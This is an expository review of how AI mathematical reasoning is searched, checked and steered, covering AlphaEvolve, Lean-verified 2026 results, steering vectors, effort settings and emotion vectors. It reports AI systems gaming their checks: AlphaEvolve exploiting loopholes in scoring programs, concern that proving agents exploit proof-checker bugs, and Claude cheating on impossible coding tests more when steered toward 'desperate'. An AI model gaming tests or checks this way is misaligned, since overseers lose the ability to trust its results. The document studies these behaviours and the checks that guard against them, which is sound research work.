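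AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variations of the problem it was working on, tried to prove them, and learned from the successful proofs until it could solve the original. This amounts to a learning-rate control that someone switches on while the system works on a problem. Learning during proof conflicts with the simple version of the hypothesis, in which proof needs little or no learning.

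Lean removes one of the main risks, which is learning from false rewards. The reinforcement learners described earlier couldn't tell a false reward from a real change in the world, but AlphaProof learned only from proofs that Lean's kernel had accepted. It could still spend its training on correct proofs of useless variations. The extra training also changes the core's weights, so restoring the earlier model requires a saved copy. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no score for AlphaProof without the extra training, so it is unclear how much that training contributed to the result.

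### A population of programs

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, looks for mathematical objects, such as a graph with as many edges as possible and no triangles. It searches by altering computer programs that produce these objects, rather than by changing a graph one edge at a time. It runs each program in a population and scores the output. A language model then writes altered versions of some of the better programs, and the best of these go into the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

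A call to a language model takes much more time and computation than changing one edge of a graph. In AlphaEvolve's "search mode", each program in the population is therefore itself a search method. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One call to the model can thus start a search through millions of candidates, with little computation for each.

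Programs that search broadly tend to score best early in a run, but programs that make small, specialised refinements replace them close to a good solution. This resembles annealing without the fixed cooling schedule that Aston-Jones and Cohen objected to, because a broad searcher drops out of the population only once it stops finding improvements.

Some of the variety comes from parallel searches that exchange their best constructions, and some comes from mixing models. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong language model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. Even so, runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs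 that occasionally used a cheap one. The researchers attribute this to the variance that the weaker model's ideas add, although those ideas are generally worse. Unlike a higher temperature, a second model may introduce a different approach to the whole problem.

AlphaEvolve also has a "generalizer mode", in which a program must solve the problem for every size n and is scored on its performance across a range of sizes. The team got more general programs by showing the model its earlier solutions only for small n. Switching modes requires a new prompt and a new scoring program but leaves the language model unchanged, so the switch is fully separate from the core. However, the scoring program shares a drawback with prompts in that it contains knowledge of the task.

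A one-sentence hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's search for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite space such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane of q² points, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out about q log q points. The researchers then added to the prompt a theorem that some set leaves out about q^(3/2) points, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the figure in the hint. At q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about eleven times q log q.

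Georgiev and colleagues also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring. This happened, for instance, when a scoring program checked only a limited number of points to test whether a function was positive. A wide search will also turn up the checker's mistakes, and it will find more of them as it gets better. Georgiev and colleagues would like AlphaEvolve to choose its own search settings and adapt them during a run, which would give it a control layer.

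### One problem from pattern to formal proof

Consider a three-dimensional space whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and arithmetic wraps round at p. The space has p³ points, and each line has p. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and the problem is to make one with as few points as possible. For p = 5, the space has 125 points and 31 directions.

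Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode and scored each program on the average relative size of its sets over many large primes. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, it found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. At p = 5 this comes to 53. One can confirm this case by hand, since the set has 9 points in each of four layers of the space and 17 in the fifth. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified remainder of order p, so the improvement was small.

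A pattern that holds for every prime tested may still fail for another, so the team gave the program to Deep Think, a reasoning system based on Gemini, which derived the formula and an ordinary written proof. The team checked the formula against the actual sizes for several primes. To be certain, they then had AlphaProof turn the proof into Lean code.

This chain did not work in four dimensions, because Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and AlphaProof could handle only proofs whose steps were already available in Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics. There was also no exact formula for the size, so the researchers couldn't compare the claim with a count. They checked the proof themselves, and did the same in five dimensions.

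None of these systems had a setting that switched it from searching to proving. Each had its own job, and the human team controlled the process by deciding when a pattern looked good enough to pass on.

### How the results of 2026 came about

In 2026 general-purpose models began to do more of this work themselves. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recounts that the model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, and that the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports OpenAI's statement that it had neither trained the model specifically for mathematics nor tailored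 it to search through proof strategies. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians to check, and they produced a 19-page companion to it.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, announced in July, hardly needed a checker because a patient reader can verify it by hand. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by polynomial formulas. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes the space around a point, and the conjecture was that the whole map must then be reversible. The counterexample is a map from three dimensions to three whose determinant is −2 everywhere. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it is not reversible.

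The map was harder to find. Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, with 1,329 non-constant terms that must all vanish. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao therefore thinks brute force was very unlikely to find the map. Mathematicians explained it only afterwards. Roughly, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A cubic with three different factors splits into such a pair in three ways, so three points map to one.

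Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the announcement. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently checked the map in Isabelle, another proof-checking system. Their paper, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, reports that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Later that week, Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that nobody had yet published the prompt or the model's output.

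Anthropic has given a much fuller account of a result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on one vertical line. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 per cent of them. Anthropic reported that month that a research version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2 per cent, after a staff member who was not a mathematician asked it to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis itself.

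Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When the staff member told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (other runs of the same model, each with its own task). According to Anthropic, two subagents developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 tried to come up with new ones and failed, 13 checked arguments, and two helped write the paper. Subagents also searched for counterexamples, checked 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and proved it again from scratch. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied the proof, and Claude and another employee produced a version in Lean.

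Here the same model searched for ideas and checked them in different roles, which is close to what the hypothesis proposes. However, a written instruction switched the model between roles, and such an instruction can include knowledge of the task.

The staff member's messages look more like a control variable. They were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself", which contain no number theory. Anthropic thinks they helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress, and used similar encouragement in a prompt for the Jacobian problem. OpenAI released a prompt with one of its proofs, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was there to get the model to "put in the effort". Effort may be a separate setting from randomness and learning. The zeta result is weak evidence for this, because the second attempt also differed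 from the first in its use of subagents, and Anthropic reports no comparable run without the encouragement.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released on 20 November, came from a closer collaboration. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Alpöge describes starting from two different ideas that worked together in a simpler "toy setting" and guiding the work to the right situation to copy it. From there Claude took the lead. In one step, for a sum of length X, it suggested chaining together √X theta lifts, a construction from number theory, and Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge's timeline of the advances runs from 6 October to 16 November.

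So a person chose where to search, and the model did much of the searching. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. According to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians nevertheless certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks.

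Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was in Mathlib before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the exported proof establishes is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

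Breitner explains that one checker was not enough because in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and for a short time they found many in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an agent told to prove a theorem might find it easier to exploit such a bug. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but AlphaEvolve's loopholes make the worry reasonable. Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. The communities used it on Alpöge's code.

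### When a long search goes stale

A proof checker can reject a false proof, but it can't keep a search productive. One independent developer ran a language model in a loop, feeding the end of each burst of text into the next, and set it a difficult problem in number theory. The model worked well for nearly an hour. Then progress stalled, and its memory, which the system kept compressing to save space, filled up with failed attempts. The model began to repeat itself, sometimes going over the same real ideas until they yielded nothing new, and sometimes drifting into mantras about presence and gratitude or anxious talk of cages and constraints.

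Telling the model to stop or giving it a new topic had little effect on the mantras. Deleting the most recent stretch of text before the next burst worked reliably, although other kinds of loop then appeared. The developer eventually added a second language model to watch for loops. When it detects one, it interrupts the first model, deletes the recent text and inserts a short note, and the first model then continues.

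The weights stayed the same throughout, so the core had not lost any skill. The problem was in the context, so deleting text could help. Temperature and learning rate would have been the wrong controls to use. The developer doesn't know why the loops start. It suggests that the model may have learned something like a loss of motivation from human writing, or that later training may have produced it.

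The monitor moves the system off an activity that is no longer rewarding, a role that adaptive gain theory gives to the frontal areas that track reward. But the evidence is the developer's informal account. The developer measured how the monitor changed the system's scores on two checklists of possible signs of consciousness, but gives no figures on whether the system solved more problems.

Claude's work on the zeta function also went through hundreds of failures. Using subagents may have limited the effect of these failures, since each subagent could start with a fresh context and leave its dead ends behind. A transcript published by Anthropic shows one subagent doing its visible thinking in files of notes and draft proofs, which keep results without keeping every failed attempt in view. Nobody has tested whether this is why the second attempt went deeper.

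### One core or several

The case for a single core became much stronger in 2026, when one model took part in all three stages of work on ten new results. In a description quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI says an early version of its Astra model found the arguments, using tokens worth roughly $2,000, then helped people write them up and afterwards formalised them in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that its staff helped with the manuscripts and the Lean code, while the model produced the arguments.

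A single core also avoids a problem that arose in the Kakeya work, where Deep Think could use elliptic curves but AlphaProof couldn't. A handover between separate components fails when the receiving component lacks the mathematics that the previous one used. A model that formalises its own argument at least starts with the mathematics it used to find that argument.

Subagents and referees that share a single core also share its errors. If 13 referees each have an even chance of noticing a subagent's mistake, and they err independently, the mistake gets past all of them about once in 8,000 times. But if one mistake in ten falls in a blind spot that comes from the shared weights, at least one in ten gets through, however many referees there are. Human experts can misjudge a proof too. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted a model's attempts at ten research problems to a project called First Proof.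 It first believed that the attempt at the second problem was likely correct, but concluded that it was wrong after comments from the project and other mathematicians.

This evidence best fits a design in which one core finds and writes arguments and a separate checker, which the core cannot alter, verifies them. The checker can be much simpler than the core, since a proof kernel works without any ideas about number theory. Extra models can add variety, as the faster model did in AlphaEvolve, but they are a poor substitute for a checker because language models are similar in so many ways.

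A kernel is useful only where someone can write the goal in a formal language, and it cannot check whether that goal is the right one. According to noze, a reader who trusts the Lean check of the ten Astra results must still compare twelve formal statements with what the mathematicians meant, but doesn't have to check 249 pages of argument. The file that lists the statements gives their review status as "agent-reviewed".

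## Switching on reasoning in a base language model

The models that produced the theorems of 2026 had already been trained extensively to reason, so we can't tell from their results how much of that ability they had before the training. Comparing a thinking model with its base model is a more direct test. If the extra training mostly taught the model to turn on abilities the base model already had, then turning them on from outside should make the unchanged base model reason well.

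In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) ran this test on nine pairs of models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The result depended heavily on how the thinking model was trained to reason.

### Building the switch by hand

They first sorted the thinking model's reasoning steps into types. The model answered questions from many subjects, and they averaged its internal activity over each sentence it wrote. They then trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe every sentence using at most three features from a list. The lists they kept had only 5 to 15 features, so each feature came to represent a type of sentence, which another language model named after reading examples. The list for the smallest model includes arithmetic computation, stating known equations, answer declarations and legal findings,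 since some of the questions were about law. When they retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points, 93 per cent of the features matched between runs.

They then looked for a steering vector in the base model for each type of step. The base model read the thinking model's answers, and they marked every place where its best guess at the next token differed from the token actually there. With the base model's weights frozen, they adjusted the vector for that type of step until adding it made the thinking model's token more likely. A second small network learned how strongly to apply the vector:

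h′ = h + a(h, c)·v_c

Here h is the base model's activity at one layer, c is the type of step, v_c is the vector for that type and a is the strength. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, h has 1,536 entries. Fifteen vectors would therefore hold about 23,000 numbers and the strength network about 800,000, together about 0.05% of the model's size.

The last part determines when to steer. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder classifies the thinking model's activity, and the base model writes the next token with the corresponding vector added. With thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens.

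The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The last column gives the share recovered, averaged over MATH500, GSM8K and a third set of maths problems.

| Thinking model | Learned by | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
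| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 27 | 36 | 37 | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 39 | 55 | 59 | 81% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 64 | 76 | 88 | 62% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 61 | 82 | 96 | 68% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Imitation | 67 | 68 | 93 | −2% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Imitation | 32 | 33 | 94 | −3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Imitation | 63 | 70 | 97 | 19% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61 | 66 | 98 | 20% |
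| QwQ-32B | Both | 61 | 66 | 98 | 20% |

The four Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models were trained only by reinforcement learning, and their hybrids recovered 76 per cent of the gap on average. The four R1-Distill models were trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, and their hybrids recovered about 8 per cent on average. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 per cent for imitation, which matches the average when QwQ-32B is included with the R1-Distill models. QwQ-32B was trained on demonstrations first and then by reinforcement learning.

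The comparison at 32 billion weights is the cleanest because all three thinking models there started from the same base model and perform about equally well. The smaller pairs are harder to compare. At 1.5 billion weights, the imitation-trained model scores 93 per cent and the reinforcement-trained model only 59, so the two hybrids had very different gaps to close.

### What happened to the 91 per cent

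The October 2025 preprint of this work reported that a hybrid could recover up to 91 per cent of the gap. Every thinking model in the preprint had learned at least partly by imitation. In the final version, those same models recover little of the gap, at most 32 per cent on any of the three tests. The case for a switch therefore now depends on four ORZ models that the preprint didn't include.

The method had changed in between. Nasvytis (2025) reports in *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'* that the earlier hybrid generated several candidate continuations for each token, used the thinking model to screen them, and added a general vector for the thinking model's style. Screening gives the thinking model some influence over the wording, so part of the 91 per cent may have come from the thinking model.

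Nasvytis, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce the preprint, but his attempt is not evidence for or against the method. When he wrote his report, he had trained only three of the sixteen vectors and had no result for the hybrid. He could run only the smallest pair of models. In the preprint, that pair's base model scored 84 per cent on GSM8K and its thinking model 81, so there was no gap to recover.

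His report does help with another question. The final version puts the same two models at 74 and 91 per cent, a gap of 17 points where there was none before. Between versions, Venhoff and colleagues stopped instructing the base model to explain its reasoning step by step and gave it only the question, so that any reasoning would have to come from the steering. But the thinking models still receive a step-by-step instruction, and no control experiment gives one to an unsteered base model. A single sentence in the prompt might therefore produce some of the 76 per cent. It's hard to say how much, because the grading may have changed too.

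### How much work the thinking model still does

The controller in this experiment is large because it includes the whole thinking model, which processes every token and flags each place where it would have produced a different one. If the base model is about to copy a number wrongly, this disagreement signals the error.

A few vectors, applied occasionally, could in principle carry enough information to dictate a short answer, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that they can't. If 60 tokens in a 500-token response are steered, each with one of 15 vectors, the choices of vector could carry up to 234 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about ten.

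The control experiments are better evidence. On two of the ORZ pairs, the full method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap. It recovered only 20 to 28 per cent with randomly chosen types of step, and the hybrid did worse than the plain base model when random directions replaced the learned vectors. Steering at random positions recovered 28 per cent in the larger model and made the smaller one worse. So the learned vectors have a specific effect, and both the type of step and the timing matter. The experiments don't show whether the gains come from identifying when a certain kind of step is due or from detecting that the base model is about to make a mistake.

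Other work suggests that turning a base model into a thinking model can take far less than a second model. Venhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Ward, Riechers and Shai that recovered 73 to 90 per cent of reasoning performance with rank-1 adapters. A rank-1 adapter adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix, so changing a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The adapter measures its input along one direction and adds to the output along another. Venhoff and colleagues also cite a team that markedly improved a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning on a single well-chosen problem. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so the model presumably had most of the skill already.

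### Why imitation is different

Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, so it can strengthen only steps that the model already takes occasionally. If a base model takes a useful step once in a hundred attempts, a few hundred attempts will produce it, but at once in a billion there will be nothing to reward. Imitation doesn't have this limit, because the student trains on every token the teacher wrote, including steps the student would never have tried.

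*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by a different method, which counts a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given. By contrast, the paper describes models trained by reinforcement learning as limited to what the base model could already do.

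This bound probably loosens over a long training run. If two steps each have a one in a thousand chance, they occur together once in a million attempts. But if training first makes one of them common, the pair may occur often enough for training to reinforce it. The ORZ experiments cover models of modest size on maths problems with known answers, so it would be rash to conclude from them that the far longer training of current models teaches only timing.

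The low figures for imitation are also harder to interpret than the high ones for reinforcement. If a hybrid works, the base model must have been able to take the steps, but a hybrid can fail either because the base model lacked the skill or because the vectors were poor. The plain-language summary of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* says the failure "means" that imitation taught new skills, but in the paper itself Venhoff and colleagues allow for both explanations.

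According to the paper's appendix, 82 per cent of the steering for R1-Distill-14B on MATH500 went into restating the problem and another 17 per cent into remarks about the model's own thinking. Imitated phrasing is therefore a plausible explanation for the result in at least one pair.

 The student had picked up these habits of phrasing from its teacher, and copying them would do little for the base model's algebra.

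The title's claim therefore holds reasonably well for the models trained by reinforcement, although the two larger hybrids closed only 49 to 60 per cent of the gap on the two harder problem sets. For models trained by imitation, the claim is unsupported and may be false.

### A switch that the base model ignores

A model backtracks when it abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues showed in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* that adding a vector to a thinking model could make it backtrack more or less often. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) then investigated where that vector comes from in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. The two teams overlap, so their results are not fully independent.

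Ward and colleagues had R1-Distill-8B, a reasoning model, answer 300 questions, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where R1-Distill-8B backtracked. They then ran its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same answers and recorded the base model's activity roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each marked sentence, usually at the start of the previous sentence. They subtracted the average activity elsewhere to get a direction.

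Adding this direction to the thinking model made it write words such as "wait" far more often. Adding it to the base model, from which the direction was derived, had no such effect. A direction computed from the thinking model's activity gave the same pattern. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

The vector has almost no direct effect on the scores for words like "wait", so it doesn't simply make them more probable. It seems to represent something earlier in the process. Ward and colleagues investigated whether that might be uncertainty, but didn't get a clear result.

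This kind of control needs a signal, a behaviour and a connection between them. The base model already had the signal, an internal direction, but only the thinking model responded to it by backtracking, so training must have supplied the connection and perhaps the behaviour. Anyone who tested the direction only in the base model would have concluded that it does nothing. An internal direction works as a control only in a network that has learned to respond to it, whereas temperature needs no such training because it acts outside the network.

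This fits the hybrid experiments better than it first appears to, because R1-Distill-8B is an imitator and belongs to one of the two pairs where the hybrid recovered nothing. This also doesn't rule out backtracking in base models. In one example from Venhoff and colleagues, a steered Qwen base model got 1 as the answer to a maximisation problem, wrote that this seemed too low, tried other values and found the correct answer, 17. That model was larger, and the steering vectors were optimised to work in it.

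Ward and colleagues describe their finding as an existence proof. The direction is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so it is probably one of several triggers. They measured backtracking mostly by counting words. When they checked by hand, about 83 per cent of the sentences the count picked out were real cases.

### Effort as a setting

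Developers now mostly train a reasoning switch into their models instead of looking for an existing one. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for programmers, describes five effort levels for Claude models, from "low" to "max". The level affects how much the model thinks before answering and how often it uses tools such as web search. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", because a model on low effort still thinks about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher level.

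Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the system writes the effort value into the prompt. The setting is therefore an input, and the model's weights encode a learned response to it, as with Agent57. A programmer can get a similar effect by adding "Please think hard before responding" to the prompt. The hard limit on tokens doesn't depend on learned behaviour, but it can cut an answer off in the middle.

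Other companies offer similar settings. A guide by the software company Docker lists up to seven levels for OpenAI's models, including "none". Google's Gemini 2.5 let users set the number of thinking tokens, up to about 32,000, while Gemini 3 lets them choose a level such as "low" or "high" instead.

Anthropic's guides describe the benefits without giving test scores. For Claude Fable 5.2, the third level, "high", already gives most of the gain in capability, and "max" often adds little for its cost. With the older Opus 4.7, "max" could make the model overthink some simpler tasks.

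These settings make it more plausible that effort is a separate control, as the encouragement in Claude's zeta work suggested. But effort only sets how much work a model does. At high effort, the model may check more steps or try more ideas, so the setting alone can't switch it between proof and idea search.

### Learning when to think

In *Switch-Reasoner*, Fang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion weights to decide for themselves whether to reason before answering questions about images, including geometry problems, charts and documents. For each question, the model either answers at once or calls a "thinking tool", which does no computing and only returns an instruction to reason first and then answer. The tool call makes the decision to think a single visible action that training can reward.

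If training rewards only correct answers, the model can stop choosing between thinking first and answering directly. If thinking happens to score better early on, the model thinks more often, which leaves few direct answers for comparison. It may end up always thinking, or never thinking if direct answers score better early on. This is much like entropy collapse, but with only two options.

Fang and colleagues counter this with a balancing signal. After each batch of training questions, a controller compares how often the model used each mode and how accurate each mode was. If direct answers were clearly more accurate but rare, it reduces the reward for thinking in the next batch. It does the reverse if thinking was more accurate but direct answers dominated. If either mode has almost vanished, it penalises the other regardless of accuracy.

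A second signal applies to individual questions. The model answers each training question several times in each mode. If its success rate is clearly higher with thinking, it earns a bonus for choosing to think. If direct answers are reliable and thinking gives worse ones, it earns a bonus for answering directly. Otherwise the signal favors neither mode.

The table compares the result with models trained always to think or never to think. Scores are in per cent.

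| Model | Maths | All tasks | Questions with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, always thinks | 71.9 | 70.7 | 100% |
| 4B, never thinks | 43.4 | 65.0 | 0% |
| 4B, learned switch | 67.2 | 71.6 | 52% |
| 8B, always thinks | 73.6 | 71.9 | 100% |
| 8B, never thinks | 48.2 | 65.8 | 0% |
| 8B, learned switch | 68.8 | 72.2 | 38% |

The switching models score higher overall than the models that always think, but by less than one point. Their main advantage is that they use less computation, since they skip the reasoning on about half the questions or more. In maths, both models lose almost five points, presumably because they sometimes answer directly when they should have reasoned. Kong and Lin's temperature controller had the same weakness. Deciding when to be careful seems to be a separate skill, and these controllers are worse at it than a rule of always being careful.

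The balancing signal matters for the hypothesis because it is a separate control layer that exists only during training. Afterwards, the model's weights determine which mode it uses. A user can still ask for careful reasoning on a particular question in the prompt, but has to rely on the model to comply.

### Applying the four tests

The hybrid and the effort settings meet the criterion of leaving the learned weights unchanged. Switch-Reasoner's learned choice of when to reason does not, because changing the default would take more training.

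The ORZ pairs give the best evidence so far from any of the language models that the control selects skills the base model already has rather than supplying them. That evidence would be stronger if the controller couldn't solve the problems itself. A good experiment would replace the thinking model with a small classifier that reads only the base model's activity, and compare the result with an unsteered base model given a step-by-step prompt.

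These controls transfer poorly between cores. Venhoff and colleagues had to train new vectors for every pair of models, and Ward and colleagues' direction had different effects in a model and its descendant. Anthropic warns that even the same named effort level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, and advises programmers to retest their settings.

Side effects are the least studied part. The hybrid was tested only on mathematics, so the steering's effect on the base model's other behaviour is unknown. Anthropic notes that at low effort its small Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check or stop early in long tasks, which is a safety problem if the check was meant to prevent harm. Increasing reasoning can also have side effects. In *Overthinking*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) took four models with hidden information and amplified the weight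 changes made by reasoning training. The amplified models revealed their secrets up to ten times as often as the original thinking models, usually in their visible reasoning. Any large enough disturbance of the weights also brought out some of the secrets. This is useful to auditors, but it means that a control meant for reasoning can also change what a model discloses.

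## Arousal directions inside language models

Each of Venhoff and colleagues' steering vectors switched on one type of reasoning step. A vector for an emotion might act more like a global setting, affecting everything a model does at once, as arousal does in a brain. Arousal here means the intensity of the represented emotion, so terror and elation are high in arousal, while gloom and contentment are low. Terror and elation differ in valence, which is how pleasant the emotion is.

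### Finding a vector for each emotion

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of about 205,000 stories. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. To get the vector for each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

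They also recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions in which it varied, and removed those directions from every vector. This reduces the influence of things unrelated to emotion.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, raised activity along the "terrified" vector in the model's later layers.

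### Valence replicates better than arousal

Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors. This finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They compared the positions of 45 emotions on the first two axes with ratings people gave the same words in the 1970s. The first axis had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, so it accounts for 66 per cent (0.81 squared) of the variation in those ratings. The second had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal, so it accounts for 44 per cent.

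Other researchers have repeated the analysis on open models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) closely follows the procedure on a base model from Google. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) uses two smaller models trained to follow instructions. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

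| Team | Model | Valence | Arousal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B (base) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.17 or 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.21 or 0.41 |

The last two rows give the best result from any layer. Their lower arousal figures come from stories written by Apertus, and the higher ones from stories written by Gemma. Hollowell's 0.67 is close to Claude's figure but appears only in the later layers and only when the analysis includes all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated. In *Gemotions*, a replication on the larger Gemma 4 31B, the second axis runs from serene and nostalgic to stubborn and vindictive, which isn't quite arousal.

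Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with Llama 3.1-8B in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They asked the model to rate 27 emotions and looked for components of its activity that matched the ratings. The best single component matched valence at 0.89, but none matched arousal better than 0.54. Combining several components raised these figures to 0.97 and 0.87 and gave a plane with valence along one axis and arousal along the other. They found similar planes in two Qwen3 models. The emotions form a rough circle on the plane, as they do in a well-known psychological model of human feeling.

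With only 27 ratings to match, a combination of several components will fit well partly because it has several numbers to adjust. In a harder test on 44,728 human-rated single words, the valence axis correlated with the ratings at 0.71 and the arousal axis at 0.23, so the arousal axis accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in arousal ratings. Sun, Yan and colleagues point out that a single word lacks the context that arousal depends on. Hollowell's results fit this explanation. The fixed numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed it matched valence at 0.48 but arousal at only 0.18.

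The choice of stories, emotions and layer affects the arousal direction, and there is no agreed way to tell which version is right. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants an arousal setting.

### What steering changes

Steering tests whether the model uses these directions. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and about 15 per cent with "hostile".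 Bliss and hostility differ mainly in valence, so this result provides little evidence about arousal.

In experiments on cheating, Claude received programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, such as a requirement to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's shorter account of the study, describes one run in which activity along the "desperate" vector was low on the first attempt, rose after each failure and fell once a cheating solution had passed the tests. Steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat more often, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less often.

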